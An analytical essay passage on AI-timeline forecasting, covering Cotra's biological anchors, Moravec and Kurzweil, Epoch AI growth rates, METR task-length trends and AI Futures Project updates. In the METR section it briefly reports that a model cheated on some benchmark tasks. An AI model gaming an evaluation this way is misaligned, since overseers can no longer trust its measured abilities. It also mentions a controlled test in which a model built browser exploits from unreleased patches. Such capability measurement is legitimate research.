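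| Cotra, 2020 | Effective compute grows 3.6 times a year | Too slow: it grew about 10.7 times | About 2052 | Open, but Cotra has moved to an earlier date |

Moravec's dates of 2010 and 2040 come from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It also says that in about 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s.

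### Moravec's revisions

In 2004 Moravec looked back on four forecasts he had made over 25 years.

| When he made it | Operations per second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
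| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

His last date was 46 years later than his first, mostly because he changed his mind about how much anyone would spend on the machine. The price he had in mind fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. By his chart, the cost of transistors fell a hundredfold every decade, or 0.2 orders of magnitude per year, so the lower price added 32 years. His estimate for the brain also rose a hundredfold, which added ten years. Together these changes account for 42 of the 46 years.

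The hardware forecasts did well. In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer, at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, performed 1.5×10^12 operations per second, close to what he had expected by 2000. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and reached more than 10^13 operations per second. By 2017 a single V100 chip exceeded 10^13 for about $10,000, at least three years ahead of his 1988 forecast.

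Moravec's 2004 account doesn't mention human-level AI in 2010. The date probably refers to a more expensive machine. If a $10,000 computer reaches 10^13 operations per second between 2020 and 2030, and speed per dollar grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude per year, a $10 million computer gets there 15 years earlier, between 2005 and 2015. Supercomputers passed that speed by the early 2000s, but human-level AI didn't follow. This is the clearest evidence so far against the idea that AI arrives when the hardware matches a brain.

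Moravec's 1998 forecast was right about speed, though the date it came true depends on what counts as an operation. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card with a list price of $999, reached 10^14 operations per second in 2018 if we count 16-bit arithmetic. The RTX 5090 reached that speed with 32-bit arithmetic in 2025 for $1,999, which is about $1,000 in 1998 money. But Moravec also thought the machine would need 100 million megabytes of memory, and the RTX 5090 has about 3,000 times less. He was also wrong to expect that components based on quantum interference would gradually replace ordinary transistors, which chipmakers still use.

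He was half right about the economics. He doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar computer to develop a single artificial person, yet AI companies now spend far more than that on one model. But in the same paper he gave a good reason to spend that much, which was that a large computer at the factory could do the training and the makers could copy the result into any number of robots. He suggested that the factory's computer might be 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's. If Grok 4's training took 100 days, its chips together averaged about 6×10^19 FLOP/s, or 600,000 times his figure for a brain.

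Moravec also compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks by about 2048. The landscape was a better guide to the order of events than his ladder of animals, since machines got good at proofs before housework, but he placed conversation too high.

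### Kurzweil's 2029

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2×10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2019. The best graphics card at about that price, the RTX 2080 Ti, fell short by a factor of nearly 200 with 16-bit arithmetic and 1,500 with 32-bit.

Kurzweil's forecast for human-level AI is still undecided. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, each judge interviews each candidate for two hours, which makes the test much harder to pass than Turing's five-minute version. Kurzweil may well win, but a win wouldn't confirm his reasoning, because the cheap hardware he based the date on didn't arrive when he said it would.

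### What Cotra got wrong

Cotra's median forecast was about 2052, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, extended her model in 2023 by letting AI speed up AI research, which brought the date forward by about ten years.

Scott Alexander's February 2026 post-mortem, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, uses John Crox's comparison of the growth rates in these models with Epoch AI's data. Each figure in the table is a multiple per year.

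| | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

(The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3.) Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error.

Alexander says the model has to cross about twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6 times a year, that takes

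12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) = 12 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 21.6 years

At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, it takes 11.7 years, so the error in the growth rate changes the forecast by about ten years. The effect is larger in Cotra's full model, where spending growth eventually slows.

Cotra's forecast for physical compute was also low. GPT-3's training took about 3×10^23 FLOP in 2020, and growth of 2.8 times a year would have raised the largest run to about 5×10^25 by 2025. Grok 4 used ten times that. Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Alexander still considers it impressive that she more or less predicted the boom in data centres, which seems fair, since few people in 2020 would have believed that companies would spend so much.

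### Where the 30% came from

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six models published between 2012 and 2019. They stopped training each model when it was as accurate as AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, and recorded how much compute that took.

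The study's 16-month halving time implies an improvement of 68% a year (2^(12/16) = 1.68), not 30%. Cotra also had evidence that software for a standard set of optimisation problems had doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years, an improvement of 90% a year. Paul Christiano told her that an older survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She then chose a slower rate than most of this evidence suggested, for two reasons. Researchers can aim directly at an image recognition benchmark, but they can't do that for transformative AI because no such system exists to measure. A transformative model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of this adjustment, and that some readers would want to adjust in the other direction.

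About two thirds of the gap between 30% and 200%, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from the study and one third from her adjustment. Alexander attributes the study's share to matching AlexNet having become an easy task. Later research found that algorithmic progress can look ten times faster on a hard task than on an easy one. This fits Mark Xu's suggestion that new methods show most of their advantage at levels of performance the old ones can barely reach.

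The figure of 200% a year also depends on the choice of task. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Those declines reflect cheaper chips and lower profit margins as well as better algorithms, but the range suggests that no single rate of algorithmic progress will fit every ability.

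Others noticed the weak point early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained, in an aside to a longer argument about Moore's law, that Cotra had based this part of her forecast on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, writing two years after the report, expected faster algorithmic progress. He also thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for the rates at which prices fall and algorithms improve. Alexander says the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

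### One bad parameter?

Alexander concludes that the structure of the model held up, which would mean the forecast failed because of one bad parameter. Progress since 2020 has come largely from compute, it has been smooth enough to measure, and the new paradigm that Yudkowsky thought might invalidate the calculation hasn't appeared. He says that with Epoch AI's growth rates, Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030, "which matches the current vibes".

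Crox changed the compute requirement as well as the growth rates. The new growth rates alone move Davidson's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, and used this to lower the requirement about 5,000-fold, from 10^36 to about 2×10^32 effective FLOP. The two changes together give late 2028, and the average across Crox's scenarios, which include slower growth, is 2030. The 2030 date therefore depends partly on using evidence about machines to lower the requirement, which the biological anchors were supposed to provide.

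In his summary of the 2023 work, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson had warned that the training requirement was the "most subjective factor" in Cotra's model. AI Futures Project, whose forecasters include Kokotajlo, keeps the idea of effective compute but now estimates the requirement from trends in the length of coding tasks AI can complete, which it considers better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

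A reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong makes the same point, arguing that averaging several estimates helps when they are noisy measurements of the same thing or when the method behind them is sound. Cotra's anchors were guesses at an unknown requirement, and one was based mostly on counting worms. The reply gives the example of an economist who assigns a 10% chance to the second coming and a 10% chance to the arrival of helpful aliens. The two extremes might cancel out, but you would still doubt the rest of the forecast.

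The reply also argues that a change of paradigm did occur. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, so using more compute at run time can improve the answers. The author estimates that GPT-5's training used at most about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-4.5, which relied on a much larger training run, disappointed many people. Josh You of Epoch AI thinks OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

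Alexander had also noticed this change, as a bend in the trend of task lengths around 2024, but thought it too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter on the reply agreed. The commenter thought reasoning at run time had given developers about two years of progress almost free, but that buying much more progress that way soon costs more than hiring people.

It's hard to settle this from the model itself, because almost any improvement can be counted afterwards as algorithmic progress. If reasoning lets a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the training compute, effective compute has risen tenfold and the model's structure survives. The structure is therefore harder to refute than Alexander suggests, so its survival is weaker evidence for it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) provide some better support in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*,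 where they find that compute and the length of task AI can complete both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Cotra's approach would lead us to expect this, although any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will appear to be related.

Forecasters now also have a practical reason to separate the two stages of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer says a model's errors in predicting text can be used to forecast its strength after the first stage. These errors don't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code. The scaling laws that made Cotra's approach look sound mostly describe the first stage.

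### Removing the odd anchors

Alexander also claims that the strange anchors made little difference, because the highest and lowest cancel out and the estimate barely changes if only the most plausible one remains. We can test this roughly by reducing each anchor to its median and averaging the exponents with Cotra's weights. The last column assumes that effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 each year, as in Cotra's model.

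| Anchors kept | Average requirement (FLOP) | Change in date |
|---|---|---|
| All six, with Cotra's weights | 4×10^34 | None |
| All six, with equal weights | 2×10^34 | 5 months earlier |
| The three horizon lengths | 2×10^34 | 7 months earlier |
| Medium horizon only | 3×10^34 | 1 month earlier |
| Short horizon only | 10^31 | 6 years earlier |
| Long horizon only | 10^38 | 6 years later |

He is right about the odd anchors, since removing the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors moves the date by only a few months. But he is wrong that the choice between horizon lengths matters little compared with algorithmic progress. The short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, which equals more than twelve years at the rate Cotra assumed. That is slightly more than the error in the growth rate shifted her forecast.

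The anchors cancel out only because of which ones are on the list. If we replace evolution with Yudkowsky's textbook from the future, which needs about 3×10^15 operations, and give all six anchors equal weight, the average falls to about 10^30 operations and the forecast moves over seven years earlier. Few people would include the textbook, but many critics think evolution doesn't belong on the list either.

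The test also covers only the middle of the forecast. Cotra put 25% of her weight on anchors with medians of 10^31 FLOP or less. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would remove most of that early probability, which now looks like one of the better parts of her forecast.

### The largest training runs

Grok 4, from July 2025, still has the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's predecessor, Grok-3, was the first model to exceed 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025. There may be larger undisclosed runs, because some other developers disclose so little that Epoch AI has to infer a model's training compute from its test scores.

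Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to allow for algorithmic progress since then. At Epoch AI's rate of threefold a year, five years of progress multiply Grok 4's compute by 3^5, or 243, to about 1.2×10^29 effective FLOP. The last column shows when the largest training run would reach each anchor if effective compute kept growing by a factor of 10.7 a year from July 2025.

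| Anchor | FLOP | Grok 4, physical compute | Grok 4, effective compute | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 years of brain activity | 10^24 | Passed 500 times over | Passed | Already |
| Lifetime, as Cotra adjusted it | 10^28 | 20 times too little | Passed 12 times over | Already |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20,000 times too little | 80 times too little | 2027 |
| Genome | 3×10^33 | 6 million times too little | 25,000 times too little | 2029 |
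| Medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 60 million times too little | 250,000 times too little | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2×10^11 times too little | 8×10^8 times too little | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2×10^14 times too little | 8×10^11 times too little | 2037 |

Only the lifetime anchor has been reached, and by the physical count only in its unadjusted form. The world economy has not been transformed, which is fairly good evidence against that anchor. The evidence isn't decisive, because the median is the middle of a wide range and Cotra's target assumes a team that has had a few years to develop its methods. Her other five anchors have not been tested.

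Alexander considers the short horizon ruled out because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is still not human-level. He relies on measurements by METR, a research organisation that rates models by how long a person takes to do the tasks they can complete. Task length differs from Cotra's horizon, since a model could learn to do a day's work from feedback that arrives every few seconds. The short horizon is still open because no known training run has come near 10^31 effective FLOP.

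The comparison with Grok 4 also goes beyond a limit in Cotra's model. She assumed that, for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, algorithms could improve by a factor of at most 100 by 2100. Language models' algorithms improved threefold a year and reached that limit in a little over four years.

The dates in the last column depend on the largest training runs continuing to grow, which recent evidence makes less certain. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total, including reinforcement learning. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov points out that a few models could have used more, and guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 used about 3×10^26 FLOP.

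Money isn't the reason. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that the company's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annualised rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the extra compute must be going into experiments and serving customers, or into many separate models. Cotra's model follows the largest single run, so it misses much of this compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR as saying that more efficient use of compute appears to be a very large part of the recent acceleration.

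Larger training runs are possible. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. At 2×10^25 FLOP per run, that is 4.5×10^27 FLOP a month. At that rate, the site could reach Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor, measured in physical FLOP, in a little over two months.

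### What current models can do

Models are still improving quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record high on Epoch AI's index of general capability, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. They also describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, broke into six versions of Firefox without help, for about $1,000 each. It developed the attacks from patches that hadn't yet reached users.

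Alexander wrote in February that, by METR's measurements, AI could do tasks that take people hours and was about to reach tasks that take a full day. He cites AI Futures Project's guess that AI will have to manage tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously improve itself.

These results fit a world somewhere between the lifetime anchor and the medium horizon, but they don't show where between the two. Cotra's model doesn't include a way to convert a test score or a task length into the FLOP still needed. Crox's estimate of the share of research that AI can automate is an attempt at such a conversion, and it required a separate guess about how much more compute it takes to go from automating 1% of research to automating 100%.

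### Skill and luck

AI Futures Project considers the track record of brain-based forecasts "surprisingly good", particularly those of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg, compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said. This view has some merit, because most people in 2000 would have found a date in the late 2020s absurd, and it is now a respectable opinion.

But people remember only some of the forecasts. Dettmers also started from the brain's computing power and concluded in 2015 that AI was unlikely to surpass people this century. If we include his forecast, the method's dates range from 2010 to after 2100.

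The successful forecasts also aren't independent. Cotra took her figure for the brain from Carlsmith, and Davidson built on Cotra. Kokotajlo recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing the inputs he disagreed with and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked him why, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. Both are probably right, so an accurate date from the spreadsheet partly reflects the judgment of the person who chose the inputs.

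An early forecast could also have done well by luck. Alexander notes that Cotra's smaller errors happened to make her date later, as her large one did. Someone who guessed 2035 in 2020, without any comparison to biology, would now look more skilled than she does.

Moravec estimated the compute needed to run a mind but not the compute needed to train one. Machines that can hold a conversation became possible only when developers could afford very large training runs. Leaving out training made his forecast too early, while assuming that nobody would spend more than $1,000 on the machine made it too late. If human-level AI arrives near his date of 2040, that will be partly because these two errors offset each other.

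The target date is still very uncertain. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined human-level AI. When AI Futures Project revised its model in December 2025, the date for fully automated coding moved three to five years later, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence. One of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, put his median in mid-2032, with a 10% chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one after 2085. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, Kurzweil's date would be off by one year and Moravec's by ten, even though Moravec's hardware forecast was nearly right and Kurzweil's was wrong by a factor of 200.

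## How much weight to give a biological comparison

Cotra combined six anchors, whose medians spanned more than ten orders of magnitude, into one forecast. She treated them as rival hypotheses, gave each a probability and added up the weighted distributions. David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, called this pragmatic and humble but thought it discarded information. He argued that all the anchors are in principle estimates of the same quantity, so the forecast should require them to agree.

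### Averaging or multiplying

Suppose one anchor gives an estimate of 10^24 FLOP for the requirement and another gives 10^34, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Plotted by exponent, the estimates are two bell curves centred on 24 and 34.

Roodman's rule, which is the standard one for independent measurements of a single quantity, is to multiply the two curves at every point and rescale the result so that the total probability is one. This gives a single narrow peak:

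centre = (24 + 34) ÷ 2 = 29, standard deviation = √(1 ÷ (1/4 + 1/4)) ≈ 1.4

Cotra's rule is to average the curves. With equal weights, the average is also 29, but the distribution has two peaks, each five orders of magnitude from the middle:

standard deviation = √(2² + 5²) ≈ 5.4

Multiplying gives a 52% chance that the requirement is between 10^28 and 10^30 FLOP. Averaging gives 2%.

Roodman admitted that it's weird for the answer to fall between two estimates, where neither puts much probability. He cared less about the formula than about making forecasters explain why their anchors disagree. His own explanation was that training happens at two levels. A lifetime of learning corresponds to training one network, and evolution corresponds to the researchers' search for a good design, in which every design they try needs its own training run. The lifetime and evolution anchors then become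 parts of one calculation, which multiplies the number of designs tried by the computation needed to train each one.

Readers who defended Cotra replied that her anchors describe different routes to transformative AI. The first transformative model can't have both a short horizon and a long one, so multiplying the distributions for those two anchors is meaningless.

The reply is right about routes. If a route that needs about 10^24 FLOP has a 50% chance of working and one that needs about 10^34 is certain to work, the requirement has a 50% chance of being near 10^24 and a 50% chance of being near 10^34, which is the averaged distribution. If both routes were certain to work, a forecaster should ignore the one that needs more compute, and neither rule would be correct. Cotra took this into account when she set her weights, since she asked which anchor best represented the least compute that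 would be enough.

Multiplying is the right rule for several independent estimates of one number, such as the FLOP/s needed to match a brain. But estimates of that number often share assumptions, and multiplying six copies of the same estimate would shrink its standard deviation from 2 to 0.8 without adding any evidence. Extreme disagreement is also a reason to doubt that two estimates are of the same number. If the two estimates above were independent measurements of one quantity, with errors as small as stated, they would differ by ten orders of magnitude only about once in 2,500 tries. It's much more likely that one of them measures something else, as with von Neumann's 10^20 bits of memory and Landauer's 10^9, which can't be sensibly combined by any method.

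### When a machine passes an anchor

If developers reach an anchor and the predicted machine doesn't appear, the forecaster should remove the probability assigned to levels below the one they have reached and rescale the rest.

For example, a forecaster might give 20% weight to a low anchor centred on 10^28 FLOP and 80% to a high anchor centred on 10^34, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If a training run then reaches 10^29 effective FLOP, about Grok 4's level, without transforming the economy, this rules out 63% of the low anchor's distribution but only 5% of the high anchor's.

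| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the low anchor | 20% | 9% |
| Median of the low anchor | 10^28 | 5×10^30 |
| Median of the whole forecast | 1.3×10^33 | 8×10^33 |
| Chance that the requirement is between 10^29 and 10^32 | 22% | 26% |

The low anchor loses more than half its weight, but the overall median rises by less than one order of magnitude. The chance that the next three orders of magnitude will be enough goes up. A failed prediction can therefore make a forecaster slightly more confident of success soon, because the lower levels no longer have any probability.

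The calculation assumes that if 10^29 FLOP were enough, somebody would have succeeded by now, but perhaps nobody has used the right kind of training. If there is only a 60% chance that enough compute would have led to success by now, we should remove only 60% of the probability below 10^29 FLOP, and the low anchor keeps a weight of 14%.

Cotra also made only a partial cut to her anchors' probabilities to account for the lack of a transformative model in 2020. Besides reducing the lifetime anchor's probability, the cut removed about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of each of the others'. She warned that her graphs hid these losses because the plotting software rescaled every curve to the same area, which made the lifetime anchor look taller after the cut. She accounted for the lifetime anchor's loss of credibility separately, when she chose the weights.

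### Many small errors and one large one

Biological estimates often multiply five or six uncertain numbers together, which sounds hopeless. But independent errors partly cancel, because some are too high and others too low. If each of n factors is typically wrong by a factor of f, the product is typically wrong by

f^√n

If an estimate multiplies six factors that are each wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 3^√6, or about 15. If all six errors went in the same direction, it would be wrong by a factor of 3^6, or 729. An estimate that is good to within a factor of 15 can still be useful when computing power grows tenfold in a few years.

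A biological comparison fails when one of its factors measures the wrong thing. Stiefel and Coggan's estimate of the power a superintelligence would need has only four factors, but one came from a simulation built to copy brain tissue rather than to match what a brain can do. Better values for the other three couldn't have corrected the result.

The rule also doesn't cover growth rates, where errors compound every year. Marius Hobbhahn criticised Cotra for using single values for these rates and reran her model with his own inputs in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. His best guess had algorithmic efficiency doubling every 1.3 to 1.6 years and a transformative model about a third the size of a brain, rather than ten times. He also gave less weight to the genome and evolution anchors. He assumed slightly slower hardware progress than Cotra had, which on its own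 would lengthen timelines.

The median forecast moved from about 2052 to 2036, and the 10th percentile moved from 2032 to 2025. More aggressive inputs gave a median of 2032, and more cautious ones gave 2041. In December 2023, Hobbhahn added that even the aggressive version now looked too slow.

### What a sensitivity analysis would have shown

A sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time and records how much the answer changes. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that Cotra did this informally, by discussing which inputs mattered most and giving readers a spreadsheet to adjust. But it suggests that a formal analysis with ranges for the growth rates would have shown that those rates were crucial.

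GPT-3's training took 3×10^23 FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3×10^34 FLOP, which is 11 orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 each year, reaching the anchor takes roughly 20 years. The table shows how other inputs change the wait, assuming steady growth.

| Input changed | Values tried | Wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's FLOP/s | 10^13 to 10^17 | 13 to 26 years |
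| Horizon length | Short anchor to long anchor | 14 to 26 years |
| Gap factor | 1 to 100 | 17 to 23 years |
| Algorithmic progress, on evidence from 2020 | Requirement halves every 13 to 36 months | 15 to 20 years |
| Algorithmic progress, at Epoch AI's later rate | Threefold a year | 12 years |

This only partly supports the suggestion. On the evidence available in 2020, algorithmic progress would have ranked below the brain's FLOP/s and the horizon length, both of which Cotra already treated as uncertain. Including the range of estimates for algorithmic progress would have allowed for a date up to five years earlier, but the rate Epoch AI later measured was outside that range. A sensitivity analysis covers only the values someone chooses to test. Cotra had researched this input least, which was a good reason to test values well beyond those in the few published studies.

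### Measuring the machines instead

Forecasters can avoid much of this by measuring what machines do. METR's task-length trend is the best-known attempt. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, has the model try it several times, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

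*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that AI models' time horizon, the length of tasks they can complete measured by how long those tasks take a person, doubled about every 196 days from 2019. From 2023, it doubled every 165 days on the original set of tasks and every 131 days on a larger set. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new version of the measure that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

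Measuring AI progress by task length is also a comparison with biology, because the length is the time people take. The same proportional increase in length can mean very different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

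Long tasks are also scarce, with only 5 of the 228 tasks in the earlier set taking people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, so its horizon was about 11 hours with those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them excluded and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the difference between the lowest and the highest equals about 16 months of progress.

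The trend is more reliable than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that would change a forecast date by only about four months. The analysis couldn't rule out that more skilled people worked on METR's harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time too.

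A more serious weakness is that METR can score most of its tasks automatically. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that, in the November update, METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Nobody knows what length or kind of task AI must complete before it transforms the economy.

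Even people who follow the trend closely misjudge it. Early in 2026 Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* she reports that Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached an estimated 12 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so November's result was already near the top of her range.

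### From text to tasks

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, uses a model's errors in predicting text. If nobody can tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, they reason, the model can do at least the part of science that goes into writing papers. A scaling law predicts how far a model's text will differ from human text at a given level of training compute. From that difference, one can calculate how much text a perfect judge would need to tell them apart:

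words or word-pieces needed = ln(odds required) ÷ average evidence in each

If each token carries 0.01 units of evidence, an ideal judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs ln(100) ÷ 0.01, or about 460 tokens. Under commonly used scaling laws, making the judge read ten times as much text before spotting the difference takes roughly a million times more compute. People are much worse judges than the ideal one, so the method also needs an estimate of how much worse they are.

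This method bases the forecast on a measured relationship instead of the brain, but a forecaster still has to decide how long a passage the model must write without being distinguishable from a person. The result is also closer to an upper bound than a predicted date, since a model could do useful research without writing like a person. The most similar method in 2026 is OpenAI's proposal to track progress by how well models predict text. Kaplan's objection that prediction errors don't capture what models learn through reinforcement learning applies to both methods.

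### Keeping the compute and replacing the anchors

The AI Futures Project keeps Cotra's idea that effective compute has to reach a threshold, but doesn't use the brain to set it. Its first target is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The original version derived the threshold from METR's task lengths. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses", because it is unclear what task length an automated coder needs, or whether any finite length would be enough.

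They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's inputs in August 2026 were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20:

log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028, but the present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was biased downwards, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would move the date to 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to late 2027.

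The project's forecasters also predicted dates from AI companies' revenue, and were encouraged that all three methods gave similar results. The methods share much of the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be. Each forecaster weights the methods separately and then adds other considerations. In August, their median dates for an automated coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

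A model like this can be as fragile as Cotra's. It has 33 parameters, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing only the one that controls whether task lengths grow faster than exponentially could move the forecast date from 2028 to 2049. The paper presents an alternative model with eight parameters.

The forecasts also change quickly. Between December and April, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* attributes this partly to Claude Opus 4.6, which impressed him so much that he reduced the required task length from three years to one. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) had found that progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*.

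The largest change came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, they had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance, even in their most aggressive forecast.

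They reran the model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which again cuts off part of a distribution and rescales the rest. The median date for AI that outperforms a company's whole human research staff became February 2027. They gave this result only partial weight, and all of them now expect such AI sometime in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

That confidence seems too high. When an outcome happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong, and the simulations that matched the outcome may be wrong in the same way. The evidence is also hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

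### Possibility, bounds and dates

A biological comparison deserves heavy weight as evidence that something is possible, but only for what the living system actually does. Brains show that general intelligence can run on 20 watts, and ribosomes show that molecular machines can build things by following a program. People rarely dispute these claims, and the claims they do dispute tend to go beyond what the biological example shows. The ribosome gives much less support to Drexler's factories than to designed proteins, which chemists have since made, because nothing in a cell builds with diamond in a vacuum.

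Bounds drawn from biology deserve moderate weight. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is a reasonable guess at what is enough to match a brain, and LLaMa-3.1-405B's success in conversation shows why a figure like Dettmers's 10^21 is a poor lower bound on what a machine needs. But an upper bound on training compute depends on having a training method that would work. *Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* points out that we don't know how to specify a set of possible designs that contains a general intelligence and that a computer can search efficiently. Without such a set, even as much compute as evolution used might not be enough.

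Cotra thought there was an 80% chance that the long-horizon network or something cheaper would work, though she could see how someone might say one in three. If there is a 90% chance that developers can afford that route by a certain year, her estimate implies a 72% chance that they could have transformative AI by then. The lower estimate implies a 30% chance, even though it is combined with the same biological measurement.

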